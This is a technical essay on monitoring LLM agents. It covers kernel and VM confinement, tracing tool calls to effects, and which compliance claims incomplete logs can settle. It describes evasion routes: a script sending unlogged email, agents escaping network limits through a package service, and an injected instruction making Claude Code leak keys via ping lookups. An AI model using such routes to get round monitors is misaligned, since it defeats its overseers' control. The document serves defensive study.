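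KAIROS has an advantage here because its virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel is still inside the boundary and needs another flaw to escape, either in the virtual machine software or in the host programs that handle files and network traffic. For an agent that runs code from strangers, this seems a good reason to prefer a virtual machine to a container, which shares the host's kernel.

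KAIROS does not satisfy Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. Hempel and colleagues state that a user must trust the host, the isolation layer and the monitor, and they assume that all three are correct. The host's operating system alone is far larger than GCOS III, which Anderson already considered too large to analyse. A firm that uses KAIROS can reasonably claim that every file change and network request passed through the monitor, if it states this assumption with the claim and keeps the host's software up to date.

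## What a low-level check can no longer see

KAIROS would record the email the office script sends, and AgentBouncer would receive the script's request to delete the draft. But the firm's rules are about emails, customers and approvals, while a kernel or proxy handles file paths, network addresses and bytes. So even a complete record of system calls and network requests may not show whether an email was sent without approval.

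### The office rule in boundary events

Rule (1) was □(send → ◆approved). To check it at the edge of a virtual machine, the firm has to define "send" and "approved" using the five fields of a boundary event: channel, direction, operation, object and content. A first attempt might be:

- send(e): the channel is the network, the direction is out, the request is an email, and its recipient is external.
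- approved(e): the channel is the user's terminal, the direction is in, and the content means "yes".

The record supplies the channel and direction, and the firm has to supply the rest.

| Notion in the rule | What the firm must add | What the record may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The request is an email | A list of the mail services' addresses and of the operations that send mail | Emails sent through a service that is not on the list |
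| The recipient | A program that reads each service's message format | The recipient, if the request only names a saved draft |
| The recipient is external | A directory of staff addresses | The members of a mailing list kept elsewhere |
| The user approved | The question that the "yes" answered | An approval by telephone, or what the user took the question to cover |

Many mail services let a program send a saved draft with a request that contains only the draft's number, so the request doesn't show the recipient. If the agent saved the draft in the same session, the checker can find the recipient in an earlier event. If the sales clerk saved it yesterday in a browser, the recipient isn't in the agent's trace, and the checker has to look it up in the mail service.

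Another problem with the strict version of the rule, which ties each approval to one message, is that no one can tell from the trace which message the user approved. The question "Send the quote to the customer?" gives neither an address nor a version of the quote. The firm can fix this by having `ask_approval` display the recipient and the full text.

The general condition is simple to state. Let h<sub>B</sub> be the boundary events of a run and h<sub>E</sub> its emails and approvals. The checker needs a translation *t* such that

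t(h<sub>B</sub>) = h<sub>E</sub> for every possible history.

Such a translation exists exactly when no two histories have the same boundary events but different emails or approvals. If draft 17 could be addressed to either a customer or a colleague, two such histories exist. By Lemma 1, a sound procedure may then have to answer "undecidable". The record is complete for network requests, but scope fails because the requests do not determine whether the rule holds.

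System calls contain even less information. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents as they run, notes that kernel hooks receive calls such as `connect()` and `write()` but no action called "send email". It accepts kernel monitoring as a way to enforce fixed prohibitions on addresses, files or system calls. But a product that relies on kernel monitoring alone cannot claim to meet the specification, because many decisions depend on the user's request or on earlier actions.

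Rule (2), which bans deletions, translates better, but a literal ban would fail almost at once because ordinary programs constantly delete temporary files. A program can also remove a file by renaming another file over it. Argus, the system presented in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, treats both operations as deletions. It lets the agent delete files created during the session, but holds the deletion of an older file until something authorises it. A kernel can check whether a file existed before the session, which is a reasonable substitute for whether somebody wants it.

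### How many rules a kernel can decide

Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules for agents from the instruction files of 64 software projects. A kernel could in principle decide 29% of them from a single event and another 16% from a sequence of events. A further 38% depended on the contents of files, and 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or wording.

Most rules also left out details that a checker needs. Of the 1,127 rules that concerned something observable in the system, only 26.4% specified the relevant commands and paths. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs its tests, and 9.4% required knowledge of the current task. The researchers give "Do not update dependencies without approval" as an example of the last group, and the office firm's rule (1) has the same form.

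A language model can fill in many of these details. GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules that a kernel could enforce into ActPlane's rule language, at about $0.028 each. In the test with 38 rules, ActPlane initially detected 77.2% of violations. After a model revised the rules behind the failures once, ActPlane detected 94.7%. The model was given the failed runs for this revision, so the higher figure probably overstates performance on new violations. But the improvement shows that many of the misses came from the translation, not from gaps in the kernel's coverage.

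### The missing layers

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, gives a structural explanation for this gap. Conventional systems divide enforcement among layers, and each layer makes the decisions it has the information to make. For example, the operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. The paper argues that an agent turns a high-level instruction into low-level actions with no layers in between.

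Agents also have no fixed set of actions. A policy for a phone app can refer to a known list of operations, but an agent combines tools as it works and can visit any web address. In a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", the meaning of "sensitive" depends on context, and formal policy languages cannot express it.

The paper is right about the gap, but it overstates the absence of layers. A harness with typed tools is a middle layer, since a call to `send_email` has a name and a recipient. But the agent can bypass the harness. A script on a web page normally reaches the network only through the browser, whereas the office script requests a connection directly from the kernel. Unless the firm removes the shell, it has to check at a lower level, where a check covers more effects but provides less information about each one.

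### Identifiers carried from the call to the effect

A firm can try to join the records from both levels instead of choosing one. The most direct method is to attach an identifier to each tool call and pass it with the resulting request. Toyoda and colleagues did this in their replayed runs, using a metadata field in MCP or a header in the web request. The control copied the identifier from the request into its own record, which made invented identifiers detectable.

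For the office agent, the `send_email` entry and the outgoing request would share an identifier. The checker could then read the recipient from the tool call and confirm at the boundary that the email was sent. This helps mainly with accuracy, because comparing the two records would reveal an email that was never sent or a retry that delivered one twice.

Identifiers do not restore completeness, because the harness never issued the script's email request and so the email has no identifier. When an action crossed no check point, Toyoda and colleagues had to match it to kernel events by its target, which they had fixed in advance. A firm can't do that with real traffic, but it can refuse any mail-service request that lacks a valid identifier. The script's email would then fail unless the script could copy an identifier from the harness.

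A matching identifier also does not guarantee that the program received the command in the log. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) traces a call through five steps as the harness encodes the arguments, other software passes them on, and the program parses them again. Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. The agent's record does not contain what each step received, so people wrongly blame the model for the altered command. To restore the log's accuracy, the firm would have to record the arguments at both ends and compare them.

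### Attribution by process tree

Argus attributes effects to an agent without relying on the harness. The kernel keeps a list of the agent's processes and adds each child when a listed process creates it, so Argus covers the child from its first instruction. Events pass through a single buffer in the order they arrive.

This method can restore completeness for the agent's descendant processes, within the limits of the installed hooks, and it preserves the order of their events. Argus would attribute the office script's connection to the agent. But scope still fails, because once Argus has authorised the mail service's network address, it does not distinguish between recipients. The method also misses scheduled jobs, which run outside the agent's process tree.

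A process tree shows which agent caused an event but not always which tool call. To find the call, *AgentSight* also looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and for file names, web addresses or commands that appear both in the reply and in a later system call. *AgentSight* claims that these signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but it also describes the linking as heuristic. Two tool calls that start together fall within the same time window, and a script that builds a web address as it runs may share no text with the reply. The links can help an investigator, but they are too uncertain to use as a premise in a proof.

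Argus checks approvals more strictly. It accepts text as the user's only if it matches input that arrived through the agent's command line, its terminal or a designated local connection. If a harness filled in "yes" after a minute's silence, Argus would not attribute it to the user. However, Argus grants rights only over targets that the user's own text names. A bare "yes" names no target, so if the mail service was not already authorised, a language model would make the decision.

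### Limits set by the tool call

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, reverse the direction of the join. Their design uses the decision about a tool call to set limits that the kernel then enforces:

1. Fixed rules compare the call with the tool's declared permissions and the agent's own maximum rights.
2. A language model reviews the call if the rules leave it unclear or the stakes are high.
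3. A privileged program works out which files, network addresses and name lookups the call may use. It installs this list in the kernel before the tool starts, and every process that the tool starts inherits it.
4. After the call, a comparison of the record with the agent's plan flags steps that the model reported but never carried out.

For a call *t*, let M<sub>t</sub> be the tool's declared permissions, S<sub>max</sub> the agent's maximum rights, and *taint* the labels that mark data from untrusted sources. The permitted system calls are

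Allow(t) = SemanticEval(t, S<sub>max</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>, taint),

and the design is meant to guarantee that no process started by *t* goes outside Allow(t). A check on tool calls needed X(c) ⊆ D(c), meaning that a tool has only the effects it declares. AgentKernel tries to enforce a version of this condition while the tool runs, so nobody has to prove it from the tool's code.

This would block both of the office script's hidden effects, even if nobody had read the script. Checking the totals only requires reading the draft, so the list would not include a network connection or permission to delete. The log would then be complete for any kind of effect that a call's limits rule out, because no such effect could occur during that call.

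The log can still miss effects when a tool stays within its limits. `send_email` needs access to the mail service, and a faulty version could use that access to send the quote to ten other people, because the list of allowed addresses covers machines, not recipients. For `run_shell`, someone or something must predict what an arbitrary command will need. Legitimate commands break if the list allows too little, but the script's email gets through if it allows too much.

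Zou and colleagues assume that the agent has no other path to its tools, model or storage, and that the host's kernel works correctly. They rely on whoever deploys the system to make the first assumption hold. They argue for the guarantee from the system's design and leave machine-checked proofs for later. The privileged program pauses a process that breaks its limits, but the process may already have sent a message by then, as with ActPlane's tracepoint mode.

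### Whether combining checks adds coverage

As the counts by placement suggested, combining controls above the kernel can add coverage, although Toyoda and colleagues claim that it adds only information. If Cov(A) is the set of routes that control A checks or prevents, then for two controls that do not interfere with each other,

Cov(A and B) = Cov(A) ∪ Cov(B).

A second control adds nothing only if the first already checks every route that the second one checks. A harness's permission chain checks the one route that an HTTP gateway is certain to check, so adding the gateway provides almost nothing new. The exceptions are tools that call a tool server themselves and protocol requests other than tool calls. The researchers mark both as conditional for the gateway alone, because it checks only requests that pass through it. They mark both as bypassed when the gateway is combined with a permission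 chain, but both should remain conditional because adding the chain does not remove the gateway's check.

The gain is larger when a gateway handles all tool servers and a filter blocks other network traffic. Together with the permission chain, this setup reduces the number of bypassed routes from nine to five. No control above the kernel covers those five, and the claim holds for them.

The other half of the claim, that combining controls adds information, is true only of effects recorded at both levels. The tool call gives the recipient of an email sent through `send_email`, but for the script's email, the tool level shows only that there was no matching call. The firm can refuse the script's email for that reason alone, but it still can't tell whether the email was external, so it can't evaluate rule (1).

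### Checked and rightly decided

A monitor can check an effect and still wrongly allow or block it. Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement, which ensures that every effect passes through the monitor, from authorisation, which determines which effects the monitor releases.

No attack disabled Argus in tests, but the share of attacks that failed varied with the operations they used. When attacks ran unusual commands, stole credentials or leaked diagnostic information, at least 73.3% failed with each of four models. When attacks used the file reads, searches and web requests that normal work also requires, only 20% to 46.7% failed with three of the models. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* attributes the weaker results to the difficulty of telling these operations from legitimate ones, a problem that more hooks would not solve.

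Wrong decisions and missing checks need different fixes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, got around network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The restrictions covered the agents' direct connections, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make outside requests on their behalf. A stricter rule for direct connections would not have stopped requests sent by the package service.

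*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes an attack on Claude Code that combined both failures. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the host name of a `ping` command. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but it wrongly exempted `ping`. To find the host, the computer sent the name, including the keys, to a server the attacker controlled, and the permission system did not check that lookup. Removing the exemption would stop `ping` from running without approval but leave lookups by other permitted commands unchecked. Sending all lookups through a checkpoint would close that gap, but the checkpoint would still need a way to tell a stolen key from an ordinary host name.

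## Which claims survive when some effects go unlogged

A firm that keeps the shell must expect some effects to go unlogged, but its log can still settle some claims. If an accurate but incomplete log records two emails, it establishes that the agent sent at least two, but not that it sent at most two. The log can settle a claim only if more events of the kinds that may be missing could not change the answer.

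### Possible histories

Let U be the set of event kinds that may be missing from a log L. For the office agent, U contains sends and deletions, because the script can do both without an entry. It does not contain approvals, as long as the user can approve only through `ask_approval`. Assume that the entries the log does have are accurate and in the right order. The possible histories, written H<sub>U</sub>(L), are then all the sequences one can make by inserting any finite number of U-events anywhere in L. The log itself is one of them, since perhaps nothing is missing. The verdict on a claim φ is

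- supported, if every h ∈ H<sub>U</sub>(L) satisfies φ;
- contradicted, if no h ∈ H<sub>U</sub>(L) satisfies φ;
- undecidable, if some satisfy it and others don't.

These are Zhao and colleagues' three verdicts, applied to one set of worlds. All these histories leave the same log, so by Lemma 1 no sound procedure that reads only the log can decide more claims.

The office log is ⟨read, shell, approved, send⟩. The possible histories include the actual one, which has an unlogged send and deletion after the shell entry. They also include implausible ones, such as one in which the agent deletes the same draft four times. Including these is cautious, because an extra history can change a definite verdict to "undecidable" but cannot produce a false verdict.

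The table gives the verdicts when events of any kind may be missing.

| Claim | The log satisfies it | The log does not satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent an email | supported | undecidable |
| The agent sent at least two emails | supported | undecidable |
| The user approved, and later the agent sent an email | supported | undecidable |
| The agent never deleted a file | undecidable | contradicted |
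| The agent sent at most two emails | undecidable | contradicted |
| Nothing happened between these two logged events | undecidable | contradicted |

If a log shows that something happened, unlogged events cannot make that claim false. An incomplete log can disprove a claim that sets a limit, but it cannot confirm one, because an unlogged event might have broken the limit. For example, an incomplete log can prove that the agent deleted a file but not that it deleted none. The claim that the agent sent exactly two emails combines both types, so a log with three or more emails disproves it and a log with fewer leaves it undecided.

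The last row refers to two particular log entries. The similar claim "some email came directly after an approval" never gets a definite verdict, because unlogged events could change the answer. If the log is ⟨approved, send⟩, something may have happened in between. If it is ⟨approved, read, send⟩, the user may have approved again after the read.

Checks that developers already run on agents behave the same way. Elkoussy and Perez test whether a search came before the final answer, whether the agent called `read_file`, and whether every entity in the answer appears in some tool result. In one example, an agent answers without any retrieval calls and fails all three tests. If that agent could also have searched and read files from inside a script, each failure would become "undecidable". If a log passes all three tests, the passes still stand as long as no answer is missing from the log, because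 additional searches and results cannot turn a pass into a failure.

### Approvals and emails

Rule (1), that every email comes after an approval, limits emails and depends on approvals, so its verdict depends on which of the two may be missing from the log. The two shortest logs that contain both events, ⟨approved, send⟩ and ⟨send, approved⟩, serve as examples.

Suppose the log may be missing some sends. The log ⟨approved, send⟩ satisfies the rule, but the possible history ⟨send, approved, send⟩ breaks it, so the verdict is "undecidable", as it is for the office agent. The log ⟨send, approved⟩ contradicts the rule, because no approval comes before its email and adding unlogged emails cannot supply one.

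Now suppose that the log may omit approvals but includes every send. The log ⟨approved, send⟩ supports the rule, since no other email was sent and the approval before this one is real. The log ⟨send, approved⟩ breaks the rule as it stands, but the user may have given an earlier approval that went unlogged, perhaps by telephone. The full sequence would then be ⟨approved, send, approved⟩, which satisfies the rule, so the verdict is "undecidable".

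| Kinds that may be missing | Log ⟨approved, send⟩ | Log ⟨send, approved⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| none | supported | contradicted |
| sends | undecidable | contradicted |
| approvals | supported | undecidable |
| both | undecidable | undecidable |

A firm that wants to show it complied should therefore focus on keeping a complete record of emails, while an investigator who wants to prove a violation needs a complete record of approvals.

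A program can compute these verdicts by tracking every state the checker could be in. The checker for rule (1) has the states "not yet approved", "approved" and "violated". If sends may be missing, the program starts with both "not yet approved" and "violated", because an email may have left before the first entry. In ⟨approved, send⟩, the approval changes "not yet approved" to "approved" and leaves "violated" as it is. The email changes neither state, so the program ends with both "approved" and "violated" and returns "undecidable". In ⟨send, approved⟩, the email changes "not yet approved" to "violated", which is then the only possible state, so the verdict is "contradicted". *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) likewise treats lost events as uncertainty about the monitor's current state, and constructs a monitor that raises no false alarms.

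The timing of a missing email matters too. Rule (1) accepts any earlier approval, so only an unlogged email sent before the first logged approval can break it. Suppose the agent had run the script after `ask_approval`, and the firm knew that emails could go unlogged only while the script was running. Every possible history would then satisfy rule (1), so the log would support it. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) uses such knowledge by representing all the traces that could have occurred during the known gaps and carrying this uncertainty through the calculation to a sound result.

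The benefit disappears if the script leaves a program running in the background, because the gap then has no known end. It also disappears under the stricter version of the rule, which the bookkeeper's copy would break, and under the time-limited policies that Kekatos and colleagues check. In those policies, an approval counts only for a set period, so an unlogged email sent at any time outside that period could break the policy.

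### The general result

A claim survives omissions if, whenever the log satisfies it, every history that could have produced that log satisfies it too. If there are finitely many kinds of event and any event may be missing from the log, the surviving claims are exactly those that say at least one of a finite list of patterns holds. A pattern holds if certain events occurred in a certain order, possibly with others in between.

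For example, "at least one approval and at least two emails" survives. It is equivalent to a list of three patterns:

approved, send, send *or* send, approved, send *or* send, send, approved.

Goubault-Larrecq, Halfon and colleagues (2019), in *The Ideal Approach to Computing Closed Subsets in Well-Quasi-Orderings*, give an example with letters in place of events. A word contains at least one *a* and two *b*s exactly when it contains *abb*, *bab* or *bba* as a subsequence. They call the general statement Haines' theorem and note that it also follows from Higman's lemma. By this lemma, any infinite sequence of words over a finite alphabet contains a word that is a subsequence of a later one.

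The theorem follows from the lemma in four steps:

1. Take a claim that survives, and call a history minimal if it satisfies the claim but no shorter subsequence of it does.
2. Every history that satisfies the claim contains a minimal one. To find it, keep replacing the history with a shorter subsequence that still satisfies the claim. This must stop, because the history is finite.
3. No minimal history is a subsequence of another. By Higman's lemma, an infinite set of words cannot have this property, so there are only finitely many minimal histories.
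4. Any history that contains a minimal one satisfies the claim, because the claim survives insertions. The minimal histories are therefore the patterns in the list.

*On the Kanazawa–Salvati Conjecture* (2026), a paper on formal languages, includes a short proof of the lemma. Call an infinite sequence of words bad if no word in it is a subsequence of a later one, and suppose that a bad sequence exists. Build one by choosing the shortest possible word at each position in turn. Since the alphabet is finite, infinitely many of the chosen words start with the same letter. Delete that letter from each of them, and drop every other word that comes after the first of them. The new sequence is also bad, because if one of its words were a subsequence of a later one, the same would be true in the original sequence. But its first shortened word is shorter than the word originally chosen for that position,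 which was already the shortest possible, so we have a contradiction.

A program can easily check for a pattern by reading the log once, looking for the pattern's first event, then the next event after that, and so on. But the list of patterns can be long. "The agent used each of ten tools" has 3,628,800 patterns, one for each order in which the agent could first have used the tools. A practical checker would test for each tool separately and then check that all ten tests passed.

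That shortcut is legitimate because joining surviving claims with "and" or "or" produces another surviving claim. *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples* (2026), which studies the same class under the name "shuffle ideals", notes that it is closed under both operations but not under negation. For instance, "The agent deleted a file" survives, but its negation, rule (2), does not.

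The theorem also covers claims that do not survive. If a log supports a claim, so does any longer log that contains it, because the longer log has fewer possible histories. The set of supporting logs is therefore closed under insertion, and a finite list of patterns describes it. By the same argument, there is a finite list of patterns that contradict the claim. These lists give a compact description of what an incomplete log can establish:

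| Claim | Patterns that support it | Patterns that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one approval and two emails | the three above | none |
| Rule (2), no deletions | none | delete |
| All approvals came before all emails, and nothing was deleted | none | send, approved *or* delete |
| Rule (1), every email came after an approval | none | none |

Missing entries affect rule (1) the most. If both emails and approvals may be missing, no log of any length can show whether the rule was followed. An unlogged email at the very beginning would break the rule in any history that otherwise satisfies it, and an unlogged approval there would make any history that otherwise breaks the rule comply.

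This result assumes a finite number of event kinds, which fails if each distinct email counts as its own kind. For example, "the agent sent the same message twice" survives any omission, but it needs a separate pattern for every possible message. The result also assumes that the log is in the right order. If entries may be shuffled as well as missing, the pattern "approved, then send" no longer survives. The surviving claims are then finite "or"-combinations of statements about counts, such as "at least one approval and at least two emails". Goubault-Larrecq and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for pairs of numbers.

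If the firm knows that some kinds of event are always logged, more claims survive, including exact counts of those events. Some surviving claims may then have no finite list of patterns, such as "The user approved an even number of times" when the log contains every approval.

### Work on lossy traces

Systems that send events to a remote monitor, or that lose them when a log fails, had this problem long before language-model agents. Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister (2017), in *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces*, give an algorithm that determines whether a monitor can soundly check a given temporal-logic formula despite a temporary loss of events and, if so, builds the monitor. They use "monotonicity" to mean that a verdict would stand even if the lost events were later recovered. They tested the method on common types of formula and on traces from Google's computer clusters and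 the media player MPlayer.

*What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) proves the division in the first table for properties of infinite runs. It calls a verdict trustworthy if the monitor would also have reached it on the original trace. When events may be lost, "true" is trustworthy only if adding events to a trace that satisfies the property can never make the trace violate it, and "false" is trustworthy only if adding events to a trace that violates the property can never make the trace satisfy it. If a verdict is trustworthy when one event may be lost, it is also trustworthy when any number may be lost.

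Kauffman and colleagues then sort the rules in an earlier survey of specifications by type. Among the rules that apply to a whole run, 37.2% say that something happens, never happens, always holds or happens a limited number of times. Each of these types has a verdict that can be trusted even when events are missing from the log. Another 56.8% require one event to come before another, as rule (1) does, so they are undecidable if both events may go missing. An incomplete log is therefore least useful for checking the rules that engineers write most often. But Kauffman and colleagues also point out that a system may guarantee delivery of some messages, which makes more rules checkable. For rule (1), a complete record of either emails or approvals is enough to allow one definite verdict.

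They also examined a channel that can change one event into another. With such a channel, no verdict is trustworthy for any property whose verdict can vary. The missing-event model therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of the remaining entries, such as the "yes" from `ask_approval`.

*Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) discusses ways of using a trace with gaps to estimate how likely a violation is. Some gaps are deliberate, because the monitoring software switches itself off at times to limit how much it slows the program. Any such estimate has to assume something about what happens during a gap. That is reasonable for a program whose normal behaviour engineers have measured, but much less so for an agent that can run code it has just written, or for an attacker who chooses to act during the gap.

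### Weaker claims that remain useful

When a log cannot support the claim a firm wants to make, it can often support a narrower one, such as a claim only about the agent's requests. The office log supports "the agent made no `send_email` call before the user said yes", because the harness handles every such call. Kekatos and colleagues likewise define an agent's observable behaviour as the trace of messages, tool calls and results, and their monitors read only that trace. A claim about requests is the right one for a developer who wants to know whether a model follows its instructions. But it requires a complete log of requests, which SWE-agent does not provide because its harness saves no record of rejected calls.

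The firm can also restrict the claim to kinds of event outside U. If φ depends only on those, inserting U-events never changes whether it is true, so φ has the same truth value in every possible history as in the log, and the verdict is always definite. For example, if the log contains every approval, "the user approved exactly once" is either supported or contradicted, even though claims about exact counts don't survive in general.

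Good engineering can move a kind of event out of U. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a component that decides whether each tool call may go ahead and stores a record of the decision before returning it, so the agent cannot receive an unrecorded permission. Several published designs instead write the record in the background or continue when logging fails, and they are most likely to lose records when the system is under stress. With this component, the log would be complete for decisions, so claims about decisions would get definite verdicts. Claims about emails would not, since a record stored beforehand may list a permitted action that never happened.

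One resource may have a complete record even when the agent's log is incomplete. If the firm keeps its quotes in a storage service that handles and records every change to them, the firm can establish that nobody deleted a quote on Tuesday, whatever the agent's scripts did elsewhere. This covers only the files in that service, and only if no one can alter the disks without going through it. Without such a record, the firm could compare the folder's contents on Monday night and Wednesday morning. The comparison can show that every quote still exists unchanged, but it is weaker evidence because someone may have deleted a file and restored it in between.

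The last option is to make the claim conditional. Let N be an assumption that at least one possible history satisfies. The log supports φ given N if

h ⊨ N ⇒ h ⊨ φ for every h ∈ H<sub>U</sub>(L).

The office log supports the claim "if no program started by `run_shell` sent an email, then every email came after an approval". The assumption is false in this case, but an investigator who sees it stated knows to open the script, where the bookkeeper's line is easy to see. The claim "every email was approved" leaves out the assumption, so it wouldn't lead an investigator to the script.

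Conditional claims are easy to abuse. Any log supports "if no unapproved email left, then every email was approved", which is worthless. An assumption is useful if somebody can check it without already knowing whether the conclusion is true, for instance that the script had a particular hash and that a named engineer had read that version. The firm should publish the condition along with the claim, because readers tend to remember only the conclusion. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes evidence records for changes in public registries. Each record lists the claims it supports and, in a separate field, the claims it does not. An office log in this format would list "no other program sent email" among the claims it does not support.

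### The March emails

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the three verdicts with records they invented. A firm's document agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The task is to check the firm's rewritten claim that every external email with an attachment sent in March met version 3 of its policy, P-7.

P-7 requires a grant for each such email. A grant is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email leaves. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. The agent writes a signed and hash-chained log, and the authorization server records grants. Every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which records deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment. The case presents the evidence in five states.

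In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. The configuration includes an approval step and lets `send_email` send to any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. It shows what the agent could do but not what it did, so the auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true.

In State B, the agent's log lists grant g-5531 for an email labelled tx-19. The server recorded a user approving this grant at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway recorded a delivery to the same recipient with the same attachment hash. The email met P-7, but the March claim still lacks support because every other delivery that month would also need a match.

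In State C, the agent's log shows that the agent sent email tx-23 to a press address on 6 March, after a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log entry lists no grant, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains none that covers the email, so the records contradict the March claim.

This verdict rests on Proposition 1 of the same paper. Suppose a policy requires a grant for every action of some class. If the records contain such an action, and the grant log is complete for the relevant period but holds no grant covering it, then "contradicted" is correct in every world that fits the records. The action happened in all those worlds, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party never records an action it did not take. No grant covered it in any of them, because a complete grant log would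 contain that grant. In the missing-event model, this is a case where the log may omit sends but not approvals, and it holds a send without an approval.

People can use the agent's mail account too, so the gateway's record alone would not prove that the agent sent tx-23. The agent's own log entry proves it, provided the log contains no invented actions. That assumption seems reasonable for entries that count against the firm, since nobody gains by inventing a violation, although a faulty harness could still log one that never happened.

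Entries that favour the firm deserve less trust, and the chat confirmation is one of them. According to the draft IETF standard that the case follows, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Zhao and colleagues prove a matching result in their Corollary 2. If a policy requires a person to approve each action with its details, and the independent records fail to show this for some action, no sound procedure can return "supported", because the records could be the same even if nobody gave that approval. The verdict on tx-23 also does not establish what the user who clicked the confirmation intended. The paper recommends that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email, which would have stopped this one.

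State D looks similar but gets a different verdict. The agent's entry for the email tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Approvals may now be missing, so the absence of a grant doesn't prove a violation, and the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues argue that an auditor would be wrong to report a violation of P-7 here but should report the lost log as a failure in its own right. That seems fair as long as the report of the lost log has consequences, because otherwise a firm could protect itself by losing the relevant records.

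Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy needs a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the policy is undecidable however many events the log holds. They note that their measure of how much of a run a log covers cannot by itself distinguish a step that did not happen from one that nobody recorded, and suggest that markers at the start and end of each step may help.

In State E, the signatures and hashes on the agent's log all verify, and the log lists three external emails with attachments. The gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server holds no matching grant, but P-7 applies only to emails that the agent sent, so the verdict on this email is "undecidable". If the gateway also recorded which program sent each message,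 its record would show whether the agent sent this one. If a person sent the email, the claim doesn't cover it. If the agent sent it and the grant log is complete for that period, Proposition 1 applies and the email alone contradicts the March claim.
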